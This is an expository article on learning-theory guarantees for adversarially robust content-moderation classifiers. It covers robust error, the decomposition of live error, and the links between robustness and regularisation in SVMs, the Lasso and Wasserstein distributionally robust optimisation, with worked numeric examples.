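# Generalisation guarantees for adversarially robust classifiers, and what they certify in content moderation

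## What an error guarantee for a moderation classifier says

A moderation classifier is a program that labels posts on an online platform as allowed or as violating the platform's rules. Engineers train it on posts that human reviewers have labelled. Once it is running, some users whose posts it removes will reword them and try again. Engineers can prepare for this with adversarial training, which trains the program on altered versions of each post as well as the original. Learning theorists have proved many theorems about classifiers of this kind. A platform needs to know whether any of these theorems bounds the error rate on posts that nobody has written yet.

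### Scores, labels and the hinge loss

A post $x$ has a label $y$, which is $+1$ if the post is violating and $-1$ if it is allowed. The classifier $f$ computes a score $h(x)$ and removes the post if the score is positive. In the simplest case the score is linear, meaning that every word has a weight and the score is the sum of the weights of the words in the post. *Regularization via Mass Transportation* (Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani, 2019) illustrates the set-up with a spam filter based on keyword frequencies. It also states the assumption behind most of the theory, that the labelled examples are drawn independently from one unknown distribution $P$ over posts and labels. Independence is already doubtful when a spam campaign pastes the same text a thousand times.

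The label is whatever the reviewer decided. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, point out that the EU's platform law leaves open which ground truth a platform should measure its accuracy against. The theory does not specify one either. Every error rate below is therefore the rate at which the classifier disagrees with the people who labelled the content.

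Minimising the number of errors directly is hard, because the count jumps from 0 to 1 as a score crosses zero. Engineers therefore minimise a surrogate loss, a better-behaved function that stands in for the count. The hinge loss is a common choice:

$$L(x,y)=\max\{0,\;1-y\,h(x)\}.$$

A violating post with a score of 2.3 has a hinge loss of 0. At a score of 0.4 the loss is 0.6, even though the classifier removes the post, because the score is below 1. At $-0.5$ the classifier leaves the post up, and the loss is 1.5. Every misclassified post has a loss of at least 1, so the average hinge loss is at least the share of misclassified posts. An upper bound on average hinge loss is therefore also an upper bound on the error rate, though it may be a loose one.

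### What the adversary may change

The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains the altered versions of $x$ that the theory allows an adversary to submit. The attack budget is the number that fixes its size. For images, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, give the standard choice,

$$U(x)=\{z:\|z-x\|_\infty\le\rho\},$$

under which each pixel value may move by at most $\rho$. Text needs a different measure. *CERT-ED* (2024), a method for making text classifiers provably robust, counts edits, where one edit deletes, inserts or substitutes a single token (here, a word). The budget is then a whole number $r$. With $r=1$, the perturbation set of "guaranteed returns on crypto" includes "guaranteed retvrns on crypto", "returns on crypto" and "guaranteed daily returns on crypto".

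These sets grow very fast with the number of edits. A twenty-word post over a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about two million neighbours at one edit and more than a trillion at two, so nobody checks them one by one.

Robust error is the probability that a random post has at least one permitted alteration that the classifier gets wrong:

$$R_U(f;P)=\Pr_{(X,Y)\sim P}\big[\exists\, z\in U(X):\ f(z)\neq Y\big].$$

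Suppose a classifier mislabels 30 out of 1,000 posts in their original wording, and mislabels at least one permitted rewording of each of another 120. Its ordinary error on those 1,000 posts is 3% and its robust error is 15%. Ordinary error is robust error when $U(x)$ contains only $x$.

The definition is pessimistic in one respect, because it counts a post as an error if a successful alteration exists, whether or not any user would find it. It also counts allowed posts that some rewording would cause the classifier to remove, though few people have a motive to reword a post that way.

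The label stays fixed at $Y$ across the whole perturbation set. If one substitution turns "selling pills, message me" into "selling books, message me", the correct label is still taken to be "violating", so a classifier that sensibly allows the post about books is counted as wrong. A larger perturbation budget covers more evasion, but it also includes more posts whose correct label has changed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning theory, therefore treats the choice of norm and radius as part of the modelling assumption. It also distinguishes evasion, where the attacker alters an input after training, from poisoning, where the attacker corrupts the training sample. Robust error concerns only evasion.

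### Four error rates and the steps between them

"The error rate" of a robust classifier may mean any of four numbers. In the table, $(x_1,y_1),\dots,(x_n,y_n)$ is the training sample, $Q$ is the distribution of posts that users intend to publish once the classifier is live, and $a(X)$ is the version of a post $X$ that its author submits.

| Quantity | Formula | Which posts | Which alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
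| Training error | $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb 1\{f(x_i)\ne y_i\}$ | training sample | none |
| Robust training error | $\frac1n\sum_i \mathbb 1\{\exists z\in U(x_i): f(z)\ne y_i\}$ | training sample | worst permitted |
| Robust error | $\Pr_{P}[\exists z\in U(X): f(z)\ne Y]$ | new posts from $P$ | worst permitted |
| Live error | $\Pr_{Q}[f(a(X))\ne Y]$ | live traffic | whatever evaders submit |

A classifier can label every training post correctly and still fail on some rewording of nearly all of them, so to get low robust training error, engineers also have to fit it to the worst permitted alterations. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, idealises adversarial training as a rule that picks, from a given class of classifiers, the one with the lowest robust training error. Real training only approximates this rule. Its search for damaging alterations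 misses some, so the robust training error that engineers measure is usually too low. Hanneke and Shaeiri cite a series of heuristic defences that stronger attacks later broke.

Sampling leads from robust training error to robust error. The difference between them is the robust generalisation gap, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) writes as

$$\mathrm{Gap}_\rho(f)=R_\rho(f)-\widehat R_\rho(f),$$

with $\rho$ for the budget and the hat for the average over the training sample. The gap can be large. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) tracks image classifiers through adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small labelled pictures, at budgets of 2, 4, 6 and 8 on a pixel scale of 255. Robust error on the training pictures keeps falling throughout. On the test pictures, performance peaks at some point and then gets worse. The effect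 is mild at a budget of 2 and more severe at the larger budgets. Montasser takes such overfitting as a sign that adversarial training, together with the classical argument that training and test error must converge, may not be enough for a guarantee.

The remaining distance, from robust error to live error, has two parts. The budget step asks whether the alterations that evaders make lie inside $U(x)$. The shift step asks whether $Q$ is still close to $P$. Let $\beta$ be the share of live posts whose submitted version falls outside the perturbation set, and let $\tau$ be the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. If every post belongs to its own perturbation set, elementary probability gives

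$$\text{live error}\;\le\;\text{robust training error}+\text{robust generalisation gap}+\beta+\tau.$$

The terms on the right correspond, in order, to the fitting, sampling, budget and shift steps. Engineers can estimate the robust training error from data they hold, and most of the theorems in this field concern the gap. A training sample of any size cannot determine $\beta$ or $\tau$, because $\beta$ depends on what evaders do and $\tau$ depends on how the traffic changes.

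### "With probability 1 − δ over the sample"

Guarantees about the gap almost always come in one form. Let $S$ be a training sample of $n$ independent draws from $P$, and $f_S$ the classifier that a fixed training procedure produces from it. The guarantee reads

$$\Pr_{S\sim P^n}\big[R_U(f_S;P)\le\varepsilon\big]\ \ge\ 1-\delta .$$

Readers easily confuse the error level $\varepsilon$, which refers to new posts, with the failure probability $\delta$, which refers to the draw of the training sample. If a thousand platforms each collected their own sample from the same distribution and ran the same procedure with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 950 or more should end up with a classifier whose robust error is at most 1%. The others had an unrepresentative sample, and their classifiers may be arbitrarily bad. A platform cannot tell from the guarantee which group it is in.

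In practice, $\delta$ is the easier of the two to shrink. Hanneke and Shaeiri's bounds depend on it only through $\log(1/\delta)$, so reducing the chance of failure from one in twenty to one in a million multiplies that term by less than five.

Many guarantees are weaker than the formula above in an important way. They compare the trained classifier with the best one in some reference class $\mathcal H$, and the bound becomes

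$$R_U(f_S;P)\le\inf_{h\in\mathcal H}R_U(h;P)+\varepsilon .$$

If the best network of a given design has a robust error of 20%, a classifier with a robust error of 21% satisfies the guarantee at $\varepsilon=0.01$, even though it is a poor classifier.

Neither formula applies to an individual post. A platform that handles ten million posts a day with an error rate of exactly 1% makes 100,000 mistakes a day on average, and the bound does not identify which posts are misclassified. Nor does it give a reliable probability that a given post is violating. *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (2020) examines confidence intervals for that quantity, the probability of a label given the features of the input. It proves that intervals valid without assumptions on the distribution have a minimum length that more data does not reduce, provided that no single input has positive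 probability. Some certificates do apply to single predictions, but they guarantee only that the prediction is stable. In *AdaptDel* (2025), another method for text, a certificate establishes that $f(z)=f(x)$ for every $z$ within $r$ edits of $x$, which can be true even when $f(x)$ is wrong.

A more practical worry is that the bound is weaker for small groups of posts. If a group makes up a share $s$ of traffic, an overall bound of $\varepsilon$ limits the error within that group only to $\varepsilon/s$. Violating posts are usually a small group. If they are 0.5% of traffic, a classifier that removes nothing has a robust error of 0.5%, since no rewording can change its output, and so it meets a guarantee of 1%.

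Published figures show that a classifier's error rate on violating posts can be far higher than its overall error rate. Wei and colleagues found that even a simple classifier reached 95% accuracy on their imbalanced data. They argue that platforms should report precision, the share of removed posts that were violating, and recall, the share of violating posts that the classifier catches. The template in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) now requires accuracy, precision and recall for each moderation system, and the largest platforms must also break these down by official EU language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) collects the first figures reported under the template, for the second half of 2025. YouTube reported an accuracy of 0.9892 and a recall of 0.0015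 for user content, while Facebook reported an accuracy of 1.0000 and a recall of 0.52.

A theorist can get around the problem by taking $P$ to be the distribution of violating posts alone, so that robust error becomes the share of violating posts that could get past the filter with some permitted rewording. But at a prevalence of 0.5%, reviewers must label about 100,000 randomly chosen posts to find 500 violating ones. Wei and colleagues propose using a classifier to decide which posts to sample more heavily, which reduces the number of labels needed to estimate recall.

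### Where a guarantee can come from

Five lines of work can be used to derive a bound. The first treats robust training as regularisation, because for some models minimising the worst-case loss is the same problem as minimising the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the weights. The second, which includes work by Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues, lets the adversary alter the whole training distribution within a set distance and uses the resulting worst-case loss as an upper confidence bound on the loss on new data. The third uses capacity arguments, including those of Montasser, Hanneke and Shaeiri, to calculate how many examples suffice for a class of classifiers of a given richness. The fourth, certification after training, computes how much alteration a particular prediction can withstand. The fifth lets the classifier abstain, and bounds its errors on unfamiliar posts together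 with the rate at which it declines to classify familiar ones.

These approaches differ on three questions that matter for moderation. The first is whether the theorem covers the neural networks that platforms run, or only linear scores and idealised training rules. The second is whether evaders stay within the perturbation set, which matters most where the bound depends on a small budget. The third is whether live traffic still resembles the training data. The capacity results rely fully on this assumption, but some of the abstention results do not require it.

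## Robust training as regularisation

A classifier that minimises the hinge loss alone often fits chance patterns in its training sample. Engineers therefore add a penalty on the size of the weights, usually a norm, and call this regularisation. The support vector machine, for example, minimises the total hinge loss plus such a penalty. The usual explanation is that the penalty helps on new data by limiting how complicated the classifier can become. Robust optimisation, which chooses parameters that minimise the worst loss over all permitted perturbations, offers another explanation. For a linear score, the penalty can equal the extra loss that an adversary with a fixed budget can cause. On this view, a regularised classifier works on new posts because it was trained to handle slightly altered versions of old ones.

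### Least squares and the Lasso

The idea began in regression, where the task is to predict a number. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, assumed that an analyst knows the data only to within a bounded error and wants to keep prediction errors small in the worst case. Their method amounts to Tikhonov regularisation, which penalises the Euclidean length of the weight vector. Analysts can compute the strength of the penalty from the bound on the data error, instead of setting it by trial and error as they often do.

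The Lasso is a regression method that penalises the sum of the absolute weights and tends to set many of them to exactly zero. Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, obtained it from a different disturbance. Let $X$ be the data table, with one row per example and one column per feature, and let $y$ be the vector of target values. The adversary may shift column $j$ by any vector of Euclidean length at most $c_j$, independently of the other columns. The worst case is then

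$$\max_{\Delta}\|y-(X+\Delta)w\|_2=\|y-Xw\|_2+\sum_j c_j|w_j|.$$

By the triangle inequality, the left side cannot exceed the right. The adversary makes them equal by shifting every column parallel to the vector of existing prediction errors, so that the increases in error add up. If a single limit instead applies to the square root of the sum of all squared changes in the table, the penalty becomes the Euclidean norm, as in El Ghaoui and Lebret.

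This reading also explains why the Lasso sets some weights to zero, since a feature keeps a nonzero weight only if it stays useful under every permitted disturbance of its column. The survey *Theory and Applications of Robust Optimization* (2010) presents regularised regression, the Lasso and the support vector machine as solutions of robust problems, and the textbook *A First Course in Sparse Optimization* (2026) still explains the Lasso's sparsity this way.

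### The theorem for support vector machines

The regression results do not carry over directly to classification, because the hinge loss is not a norm. *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2009) proves the corresponding theorem for classification. The paper's motivating examples include spam senders who alter their messages to get past a filter.

Take $n$ training posts and a linear score $h(x)=\langle w,x\rangle+b$. Let $\mathcal N_0$ be the set of disturbances that the adversary could apply to one post by spending everything on it, for instance all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|\le c$. This set must contain zero, and it must be bounded and symmetric. An uncertainty set $\mathcal N$ lists the joint disturbances $(\delta_1,\dots,\delta_n)$ that the adversary may apply to the whole training sample. Theorem 3 covers every $\mathcal N$ that lies between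 two extremes:

- In the smaller set, $\mathcal N^-$, the adversary picks one post, applies a disturbance from $\mathcal N_0$ to it and leaves the others alone.
- In the larger set, $\mathcal N^+$, the adversary divides the budget into shares $\alpha_i\ge 0$ that add up to 1, and post $i$ receives $\alpha_i\delta_i$ with $\delta_i$ in $\mathcal N_0$.

Suppose the training data are non-separable, meaning that no linear classifier labels all of them correctly. Then for every choice of $w$ and $b$,

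$$\sup_{(\delta_i)\in\mathcal N}\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,1-y_i(\langle w,x_i-\delta_i\rangle+b)\}=\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,1-y_ih(x_i)\}+\sup_{\delta\in\mathcal N_0}\langle w,\delta\rangle .$$

The proof bounds the left side above and below by the same number. The last term, denoted $s$, is the largest change in score that the full budget allows on one post.

The lower limit comes from attacking one post that the classifier gets wrong. Non-separable data always contain such a post, whatever the weights. Its hinge loss already exceeds 1, so it lies on the sloping part of the loss, and an adversary who pushes its score by $s$ in the wrong direction raises the total loss by exactly $s$. The attack changes only this post, so it belongs to $\mathcal N^-$.

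The upper limit comes from letting the adversary use $\mathcal N^+$. The score of post $i$ then moves by at most $\alpha_i s$, and the hinge loss rises by no more than the score moves. Because the shares add up to 1, the total loss rises by at most $s$. Every $\mathcal N$ between the two sets must therefore give the same answer.

When $\mathcal N_0$ contains all disturbances of norm at most $c$, the extra term is $c\|w\|_*$, where the dual norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the largest change in a linear score that a perturbation of unit size can cause. If the budget limits how far each feature may move (the maximum norm), the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights. The Euclidean norm is its own dual, so training a support vector machine with a Euclidean penalty is equivalent to training an unpenalised classifier against an adversary who can move the training posts by a total distance of $c$. The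 standard version squares the norm, which only changes the penalty coefficient that corresponds to a given $c$.

The penalty is the same whether the adversary spreads the distance $c$ over the whole sample or can tamper with only one post, since both uncertainty sets lie between the extremes.

The theorem gives the penalty a physical meaning, and Xu and colleagues draw practical advice from it. An engineer can split the training set in half, treat one half as a disturbed copy of the other, and use the direction and total size of the disturbance to choose the penalty's norm and coefficient. If the total disturbance is random with a known distribution, its expected value can serve as the coefficient. The same reasoning explains why practitioners often rescale features to similar variance, since a penalty that treats all directions alike suits only noise that is similar in every direction.

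### Four posts and two budgets

The size of the penalty depends on whether the posts share one budget or each have their own. For example, suppose each post has two features, scam vocabulary and everyday vocabulary, each scored from 0 to 1. The classifier has weights $(2,-1)$ and no offset. Two reviewers disagreed about the post $(0.5,0.5)$, so it appears once with each label, which makes the data non-separable.

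| Post | Label | Score | Hinge loss | Worst loss if this post may move by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(1,0)$ | violating ($+1$) | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| $(0,1)$ | allowed ($-1$) | $-1$ | 0 | 0.6 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | violating ($+1$) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| $(0.5,0.5)$ | allowed ($-1$) | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Total | | | 2.0 | 3.8 |

Suppose first that all four posts share a budget of 0.2 in the maximum norm. The dual norm of the weights is $2+1=3$, so the budget can shift a score by 0.6, and the theorem gives a worst total of $2.0+0.2\times3=2.6$. The adversary can reach this total by moving the allowed copy of the disputed post to $(0.7,0.3)$, where its score is 1.1 and its loss 2.1. Moving the post at $(1,0)$ instead would add no loss, because its score would still be 1.4.

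Now let every post move by 0.2 separately. The worst total is 3.8, the sum of the last column. With a budget of $\rho$ per post, the general formula is

$$\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,\;1-y_ih(x_i)+\rho\|w\|_*\},$$

which Bertsimas, Dunn and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Classification*, derive in an equivalent form. The penalty now sits inside each hinge term. Taking it outside would add 0.6 four times and give 4.4, which is too much, because the post $(1,0)$ can absorb its 0.6 without any loss. An ordinary penalty with coefficient $n\rho$ is therefore an upper bound on the per-post worst case, and usually not equal to it.

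The effects of a shared budget and a per-post budget differ more as the sample grows. If each of the four posts occurs a thousand times, the ordinary total is 2,000. A shared budget of 0.2 raises it to 2,000.6, while a budget of 0.2 per post raises it to 3,800.

Evaders on a platform act separately, and one user's rewording does not limit anyone else's. Robust error matches this by giving each post its own perturbation set. By Theorem 3, the familiar penalty corresponds to a much weaker adversary, who has one budget for the whole training set. Xu and colleagues chose that adversary deliberately, arguing that per-post budgets make the classifier too cautious because they allow the worst disturbance to strike every post at once. They cite experiments in which a norm penalty often did better than per-post robustness against neutral noise. Their objection is fair for measurement noise, which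 would not be expected to push every post towards the wrong label, but evaders have a reason to do so.

Other authors have blurred the distinction between a budget summed over all posts and a limit on each post. The abstract of Ginodi's master's thesis, *Gaussian Robust Classification* (2010), describes an adversary who may move points within a ball of fixed radius, although the first chapter gives the summed budget correctly. Bertsimas and colleagues call their per-post theorem equivalent to Theorem 3, although their appendix sets out the two uncertainty sets separately. A reader who knows the result only from these summaries could mistakenly think that a penalty coefficient of 0.2 protects against a change of 0.2 in every post.

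For linear classifiers, though, the mistake concerns only the size of the budget. Let $t>0$ be the smallest total loss that any weights can achieve against a per-post budget $\rho$. Dividing the weights and the offset by $1+\rho\|w\|_*$ gives new weights $v$ and changes no decision. If $L(v)$ is the ordinary total hinge loss of the rescaled classifier, the worst-case total loss under the per-post budget equals $L(v)/(1-\rho\|v\|_*)$. This ratio is at least $t$, so $L(v)+\rho t\|v\|_*$ is also at least $t$, with equality for the best robust weights once rescaled. These rescaled weights therefore solve an ordinary regularised problem with coefficient $c=\rho t$.

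A support vector machine with coefficient $c$ therefore makes the same decisions as one trained against a per-post budget of $c$ divided by the minimum of the first machine's penalised objective. For the four posts with $c=0.2$, that minimum is 2.4, reached at weights $(1,-1)$, so the per-post budget is about 0.083. With a thousand copies of each post and the same coefficient, the budget falls to about 0.0001. An engineer can get protection against individual evaders from an ordinary penalty, but has to increase the coefficient roughly in proportion to the number of posts.

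Bertsimas and colleagues used 75 public data sets to compare a support vector machine trained against per-post disturbances with one that had an ordinary penalty on the sum of absolute weights. The average difference in test accuracy was 0.2 ± 0.4%, partly because both methods select from the same family of decision rules when the norms match and validation data determine the strength of each method. The per-post version also beat the unpenalised hinge-loss classifier on 37 data sets and lost on 19, which supports the view that training against disturbances improves ordinary accuracy. All of these tests used unaltered data, so they don't estimate robust error.

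### When the penalty is only a bound

The equality in Theorem 3 can fail when the training data are linearly separable. If we remove the disputed post from the example, only $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ remain, and the weights $(4,-4)$ give them scores of 4 and $-4$. A shared budget of 0.2 can move a score by at most 1.6, which leaves both posts with no loss. The worst-case total loss is therefore 0, whereas the penalised formula gives 1.6. The proof of the lower bound fails because the adversary cannot move either post onto the sloping part of the hinge loss. The proof of the upper bound does not assume non-separability, so the penalised objective is still an upper bound on the worst case.

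The minimum on these two posts also changes, from 0 in the robust problem to 0.4 in the penalised problem, at weights $(1,-1)$.

Data are normally separable for support vector machines that use the Gaussian kernel, a common choice. A kernel method maps each post into a space with many more features and applies a linear classifier there. The Gaussian kernel, which treats two posts as less similar the further apart they are, corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions. A linear classifier in that space can separate any finite collection of posts, however reviewers have labelled them, unless identical posts have opposite labels. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the worst-case loss may differ from the penalised loss when the data are separable. The penalised loss is still an upper bound on the worst case.

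With a kernel, the budget limits movement in feature space rather than changes to the post itself. Xu and colleagues prove that for smooth kernels a small change to a post causes only a small movement in feature space, so protection there carries over to the posts themselves. The theorem does not cover neural networks, which learn their features during training.

In *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) show when a robust regression problem is equivalent to a penalised one. For any closed and bounded set of disturbances to the data table, they construct a penalised loss that is an upper bound on the worst-case loss. The two are always equal if the loss is a norm and the disturbance is limited by how much it can change the predictions, measured in that same norm, relative to the size of the weights. Other combinations of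 loss and disturbance set may give only an upper bound.

Their results for per-post budgets are the most relevant to moderation. If an adversary can move each row of the table by at most $\lambda$ and the loss is the sum of absolute errors, the worst-case loss is exactly the ordinary loss plus $n\lambda\|w\|_*$, because the adversary can always increase each absolute error by the full amount. The hinge loss has a flat part where some of the movement doesn't increase the loss, which is why 4.4 was higher than the true figure of 3.8.

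Least squares gives a looser result. If every entry of the table may move by up to $\lambda$, the minimum of the robust problem lies between those of two penalised problems, one with coefficient $\lambda$ and the other with coefficient $\sqrt n\,\lambda$ on the sum of absolute weights. For 10,000 examples the coefficients differ by a factor of 100. Bertsimas and Copenhaver add that when equality fails, the robust solution need not solve the penalised problem for any coefficient. The rescaling that worked for the hinge loss does not help in regression, because the size of the prediction matters as well as its sign.

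Logistic regression, which replaces the hinge with a smooth loss, behaves similarly. Bertsimas and colleagues show that a per-post budget puts $\rho\|w\|_*$ inside the exponent of each post's loss. To a first approximation, this raises the post's loss by $\rho\|w\|_*$ times the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. The increase is almost zero for posts that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

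### What the argument gives for new posts

Xu and colleagues extend the argument from training posts to new ones by treating the test sample as a perturbed copy of the training sample. Suppose each new post is a training post that has moved by $\delta_i$ and kept its label, and that the distances $\|\delta_i\|$ add up to at most $c$. The total hinge loss on the new posts is then at most the penalised training loss. For the four posts and $c = 0.2$, the loss on the new posts is at most 2.6, so the classifier makes at most two errors on them.

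This bound has an advantage over the standard theory because it does not assume that posts are independent and does not depend on how rich the class of classifiers is. It could apply to a spam campaign that recycles old messages. But a platform cannot know the total distance, or even whether every new post has a suitable partner, until reviewers have labelled the new posts.

When training and test posts are independent draws from one distribution, probability theory can supply the partners. Xu and colleagues call a training post and a test post a pair if they have the same label and lie within a distance $c$ of each other, and they use each post at most once. Let $\gamma$ be the share of test posts left without a partner. For bounded features and for all weights at once, they prove that

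$$\Pr[\text{error}]\;\le\;\gamma+c\|w\|_2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max\{0,1-y_ih(x_i)\},$$

where $\gamma$ tends to 0 as $n$ grows. Every paired post may move by the full distance $c$, so this proof relies on the per-post budget and uses the penalty only as an upper bound.

The left side is ordinary error, but the argument extends to evasion. If an evader can move a new post by a further Euclidean distance $\rho$, the altered post is within $c+\rho$ of its partner, so adding $\rho\|w\|_2$ to the right side gives a bound on robust error.

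The difficulty is the size of $\gamma$. To bound it, Xu and colleagues divide the space of posts into small cubic cells, with a separate set for each label, so that any two posts in the same cell can form a pair. If there are $T$ cells, their inequality is

$$\Pr[\gamma\ge\lambda]\le\exp\!\big(-n\lambda^2/8+(T+1)\ln 2\big).$$

With two features between 0 and 1 and $c=0.2$, there are 128 cells, and the inequality requires about 296,000 training posts to make $\gamma$ smaller than 5% with 95% probability. A keyword filter may have thousands of features, but even with ten there are about two trillion cells, and the requirement rises to roughly five quadrillion posts.

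Even if the samples match perfectly, the other terms can make the bound useless. In the example, the average hinge loss is 0.5 and the Euclidean norm of the weights is about 2.24. At $c=0.2$, the bound on the error rate is therefore at least 95%. Reducing $c$ to 0.02 lowers the bound to about 55%, but raises the number of cells to about 10,000 and the required sample size to 22 million.

Xu and colleagues also prove consistency. For a smooth kernel that is rich enough to approximate any continuous function, the error of the support vector machine converges to the lowest error any classifier could achieve, provided that $c$ shrinks slowly enough as the sample grows. This holds for every distribution of posts on the bounded space, but only in the limit, so it gives no error rate for a sample of a given size. Their example schedule for shrinking $c$ allows at most $n^{1/8}/\ln 2-1$ cells. For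 a billion training posts that is 18 cells, or nine regions of the space of posts for each label. The lowest achievable error may itself be high, since no classifier can agree with reviewers who label identical posts differently.

"Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines" concludes that robustness is the reason regularised support vector machines generalise. Its best supporting evidence is a kernel that treats two posts as unrelated unless they are identical. A support vector machine with this kernel can fit its training data almost perfectly, but it gives every unfamiliar post the same label, and its test error can stay as high as 50% however much data it receives. The regularisation penalty still protects against disturbance in the feature space, but with this kernel even the smallest change to a post moves it a long way in that space, so the penalty doesn't protect against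 changes to the posts themselves.

The example is good evidence that a classifier needs some tolerance of small changes to generalise, but it does not establish that robustness is the whole explanation. The consistency proof follows the four steps of an earlier proof by the statistician Ingo Steinwart and replaces only the last, which used measures of capacity and stability. The new step relies on counting cells, which also measures capacity, but of the space of posts instead of the class of classifiers.

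## The robust objective as a bound on test error

Xu and colleagues treated new posts as disturbed copies of old ones, but they had to count as an error every new post that had no similar post in the training sample. Comparing whole distributions avoids the need to pair posts. In Wasserstein distributionally robust optimisation, an engineer chooses the classifier whose expected loss is lowest under the worst distribution within a set Wasserstein distance of the training data. If the distribution that generates new posts is within that distance, the worst-case loss is an upper bound on the expected loss on new posts.

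### A ball around the training data

The empirical distribution $\hat P_n$ gives each of the $n$ training posts probability $1/n$. Turning it into another distribution means moving probability from some posts to others, and the Wasserstein distance is the least average cost of doing so:

$$W(Q,Q')=\inf_{\pi}\ \mathbb E_{\pi}\big[\|x-x'\|+\kappa\,\mathbb 1\{y\neq y'\}\big].$$

Here $\pi$ ranges over all ways of matching the probability in $Q$ with that in $Q'$, and $\kappa$ is the penalty for changing a label. The Wasserstein ball of radius $\eta$ contains every distribution $Q$ with $W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta$.

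Let $L_w$ be the loss of a linear classifier with weights $w$. If the true distribution $P$ lies in the ball, then for every $w$

$$\mathbb E_P[L_w]\ \le\ \sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta}\mathbb E_Q[L_w],$$

because the worst case over a set is at least as bad as any member of it. The inequality holds for all weights at once, so it also holds for weights that the engineer picks after seeing the sample. Classical theory needs a measure of capacity at this step, such as the VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues stress that their argument needs no such measure and works even for kernel classifiers with infinite VC dimension.

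If the charge $\kappa$ is infinite, labels are fixed, and every distribution in the ball has exactly the same share of violating posts as the training sample. The true share almost always differs slightly, so $P$ lies outside the ball however large the radius. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues consider it untenable in most applications to assume that labels are exact, and suggest a finite charge. They tested this on pairs of similar handwritten digits, with 500 training images. Choosing the charge on validation data raised accuracy from 95.2% to 97.0% for telling 3 from 8 with a polynomial kernel, but the gains with two other kernels were 0.3 points or less. A platform that prefers fixed labels can use separate balls for violating and allowed posts and bound the loss on each.

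### Why the worst case equals a penalty

The supremum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but a duality formula reduces it to a problem with one unknown. Gao, Chen and Kleywegt (2017), in *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Statistical Learning*, use it in this form, with labels fixed:

$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta}\mathbb E_Q[L]=\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\eta+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sup_{z}\big[L(z,y_i)-\lambda\|z-x_i\|\big]\Big\}.$$

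The number $\lambda$ is a penalty on the adversary for each unit of distance it moves probability. Any plan within the ball incurs a total penalty of at most $\lambda\eta$, so its expected loss is at most $\lambda\eta$ plus the average over posts of the largest achievable loss minus penalty. The right side is therefore an upper bound for every $\lambda$. The harder half of the duality theorem is that the two sides are equal at the $\lambda$ that minimises the right side.

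For a linear score the inner problem has a simple solution. Let $\mathrm{Lip}(L)$ be the Lipschitz constant of the loss, the most that the loss can change per unit change in the score. Moving a post by a distance $t$ changes its score by at most $t\|w\|_*$ and its loss by at most $t\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\|w\|_*$. At a price of $\mathrm{Lip}(L)\|w\|_*$ or more, movement never pays, and each inner supremum is just the ordinary loss $L(x_i,y_i)$. At any lower price the adversary can push the score so far in the bad direction that the loss climbs at its steepest rate, and the profit grows without limit. The cheapest price that keeps the right side finite is therefore $\mathrm{Lip}(L)\|w\|_*$, which gives

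$$\sup_{Q:\,W(Q,\hat P_n)\le\eta}\mathbb E_Q[L]=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^nL(x_i,y_i)+\eta\,\mathrm{Lip}(L)\,\|w\|_*.$$

The hinge loss and the logistic loss both have a Lipschitz constant of 1. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues prove the formula for convex losses, and Gao and colleagues extend it to nonconvex losses whose slope approaches its maximum at extreme scores. The formula still holds when $\kappa$, the transport cost of flipping a label, is finite, as long as flipping a training label never adds more loss per unit of transport cost than moving a post does.

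The penalty is the one Xu and colleagues derived from a shared budget, with $c=n\eta$. Here it also allows for the difference between the training sample and the distribution it was drawn from.

### Moving whole posts and splitting them

Theorem 3.20 of Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues makes the link to the older result precise by comparing two adversaries. The first may choose any distribution in the ball, while the second must move whole training posts by distances that average at most $\eta$. Moving whole posts always produces a distribution in the ball, so the first adversary does at least as much damage. With fixed labels and unrestricted features, the two do equal damage if, for every choice of weights, at least one training post lies where the loss has its steepest slope.

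For the hinge loss, this condition amounts to non-separability, as in Theorem 3 of Xu and colleagues. The logistic loss never meets the condition, because its slope approaches the maximum only as the score goes to minus infinity.

On separable data the freer adversary gains by splitting posts. In the separable pair from the previous section, with weights $(4,-4)$, moving a whole post by 0.2 caused no loss, while the penalty was 1.6. An adversary who can split a post can instead move 1% of it 100 times as far. That part's score falls from 4 to $-156$ and its loss rises to 157, which adds 1.57 to the total. Smaller fractions bring the total arbitrarily close to the penalty of 1.6.

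Such an attack puts a small amount of probability on a post 20 units away, although real features run from 0 to 1. If the ball contains only distributions over possible posts, the penalty is an upper bound on the worst case and may exceed it. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues give a convex program that computes the exact worst case for the hinge loss in this case. When the data are separable, they know of no efficient method for the adversary who moves whole posts, which is one reason they prefer the ball.

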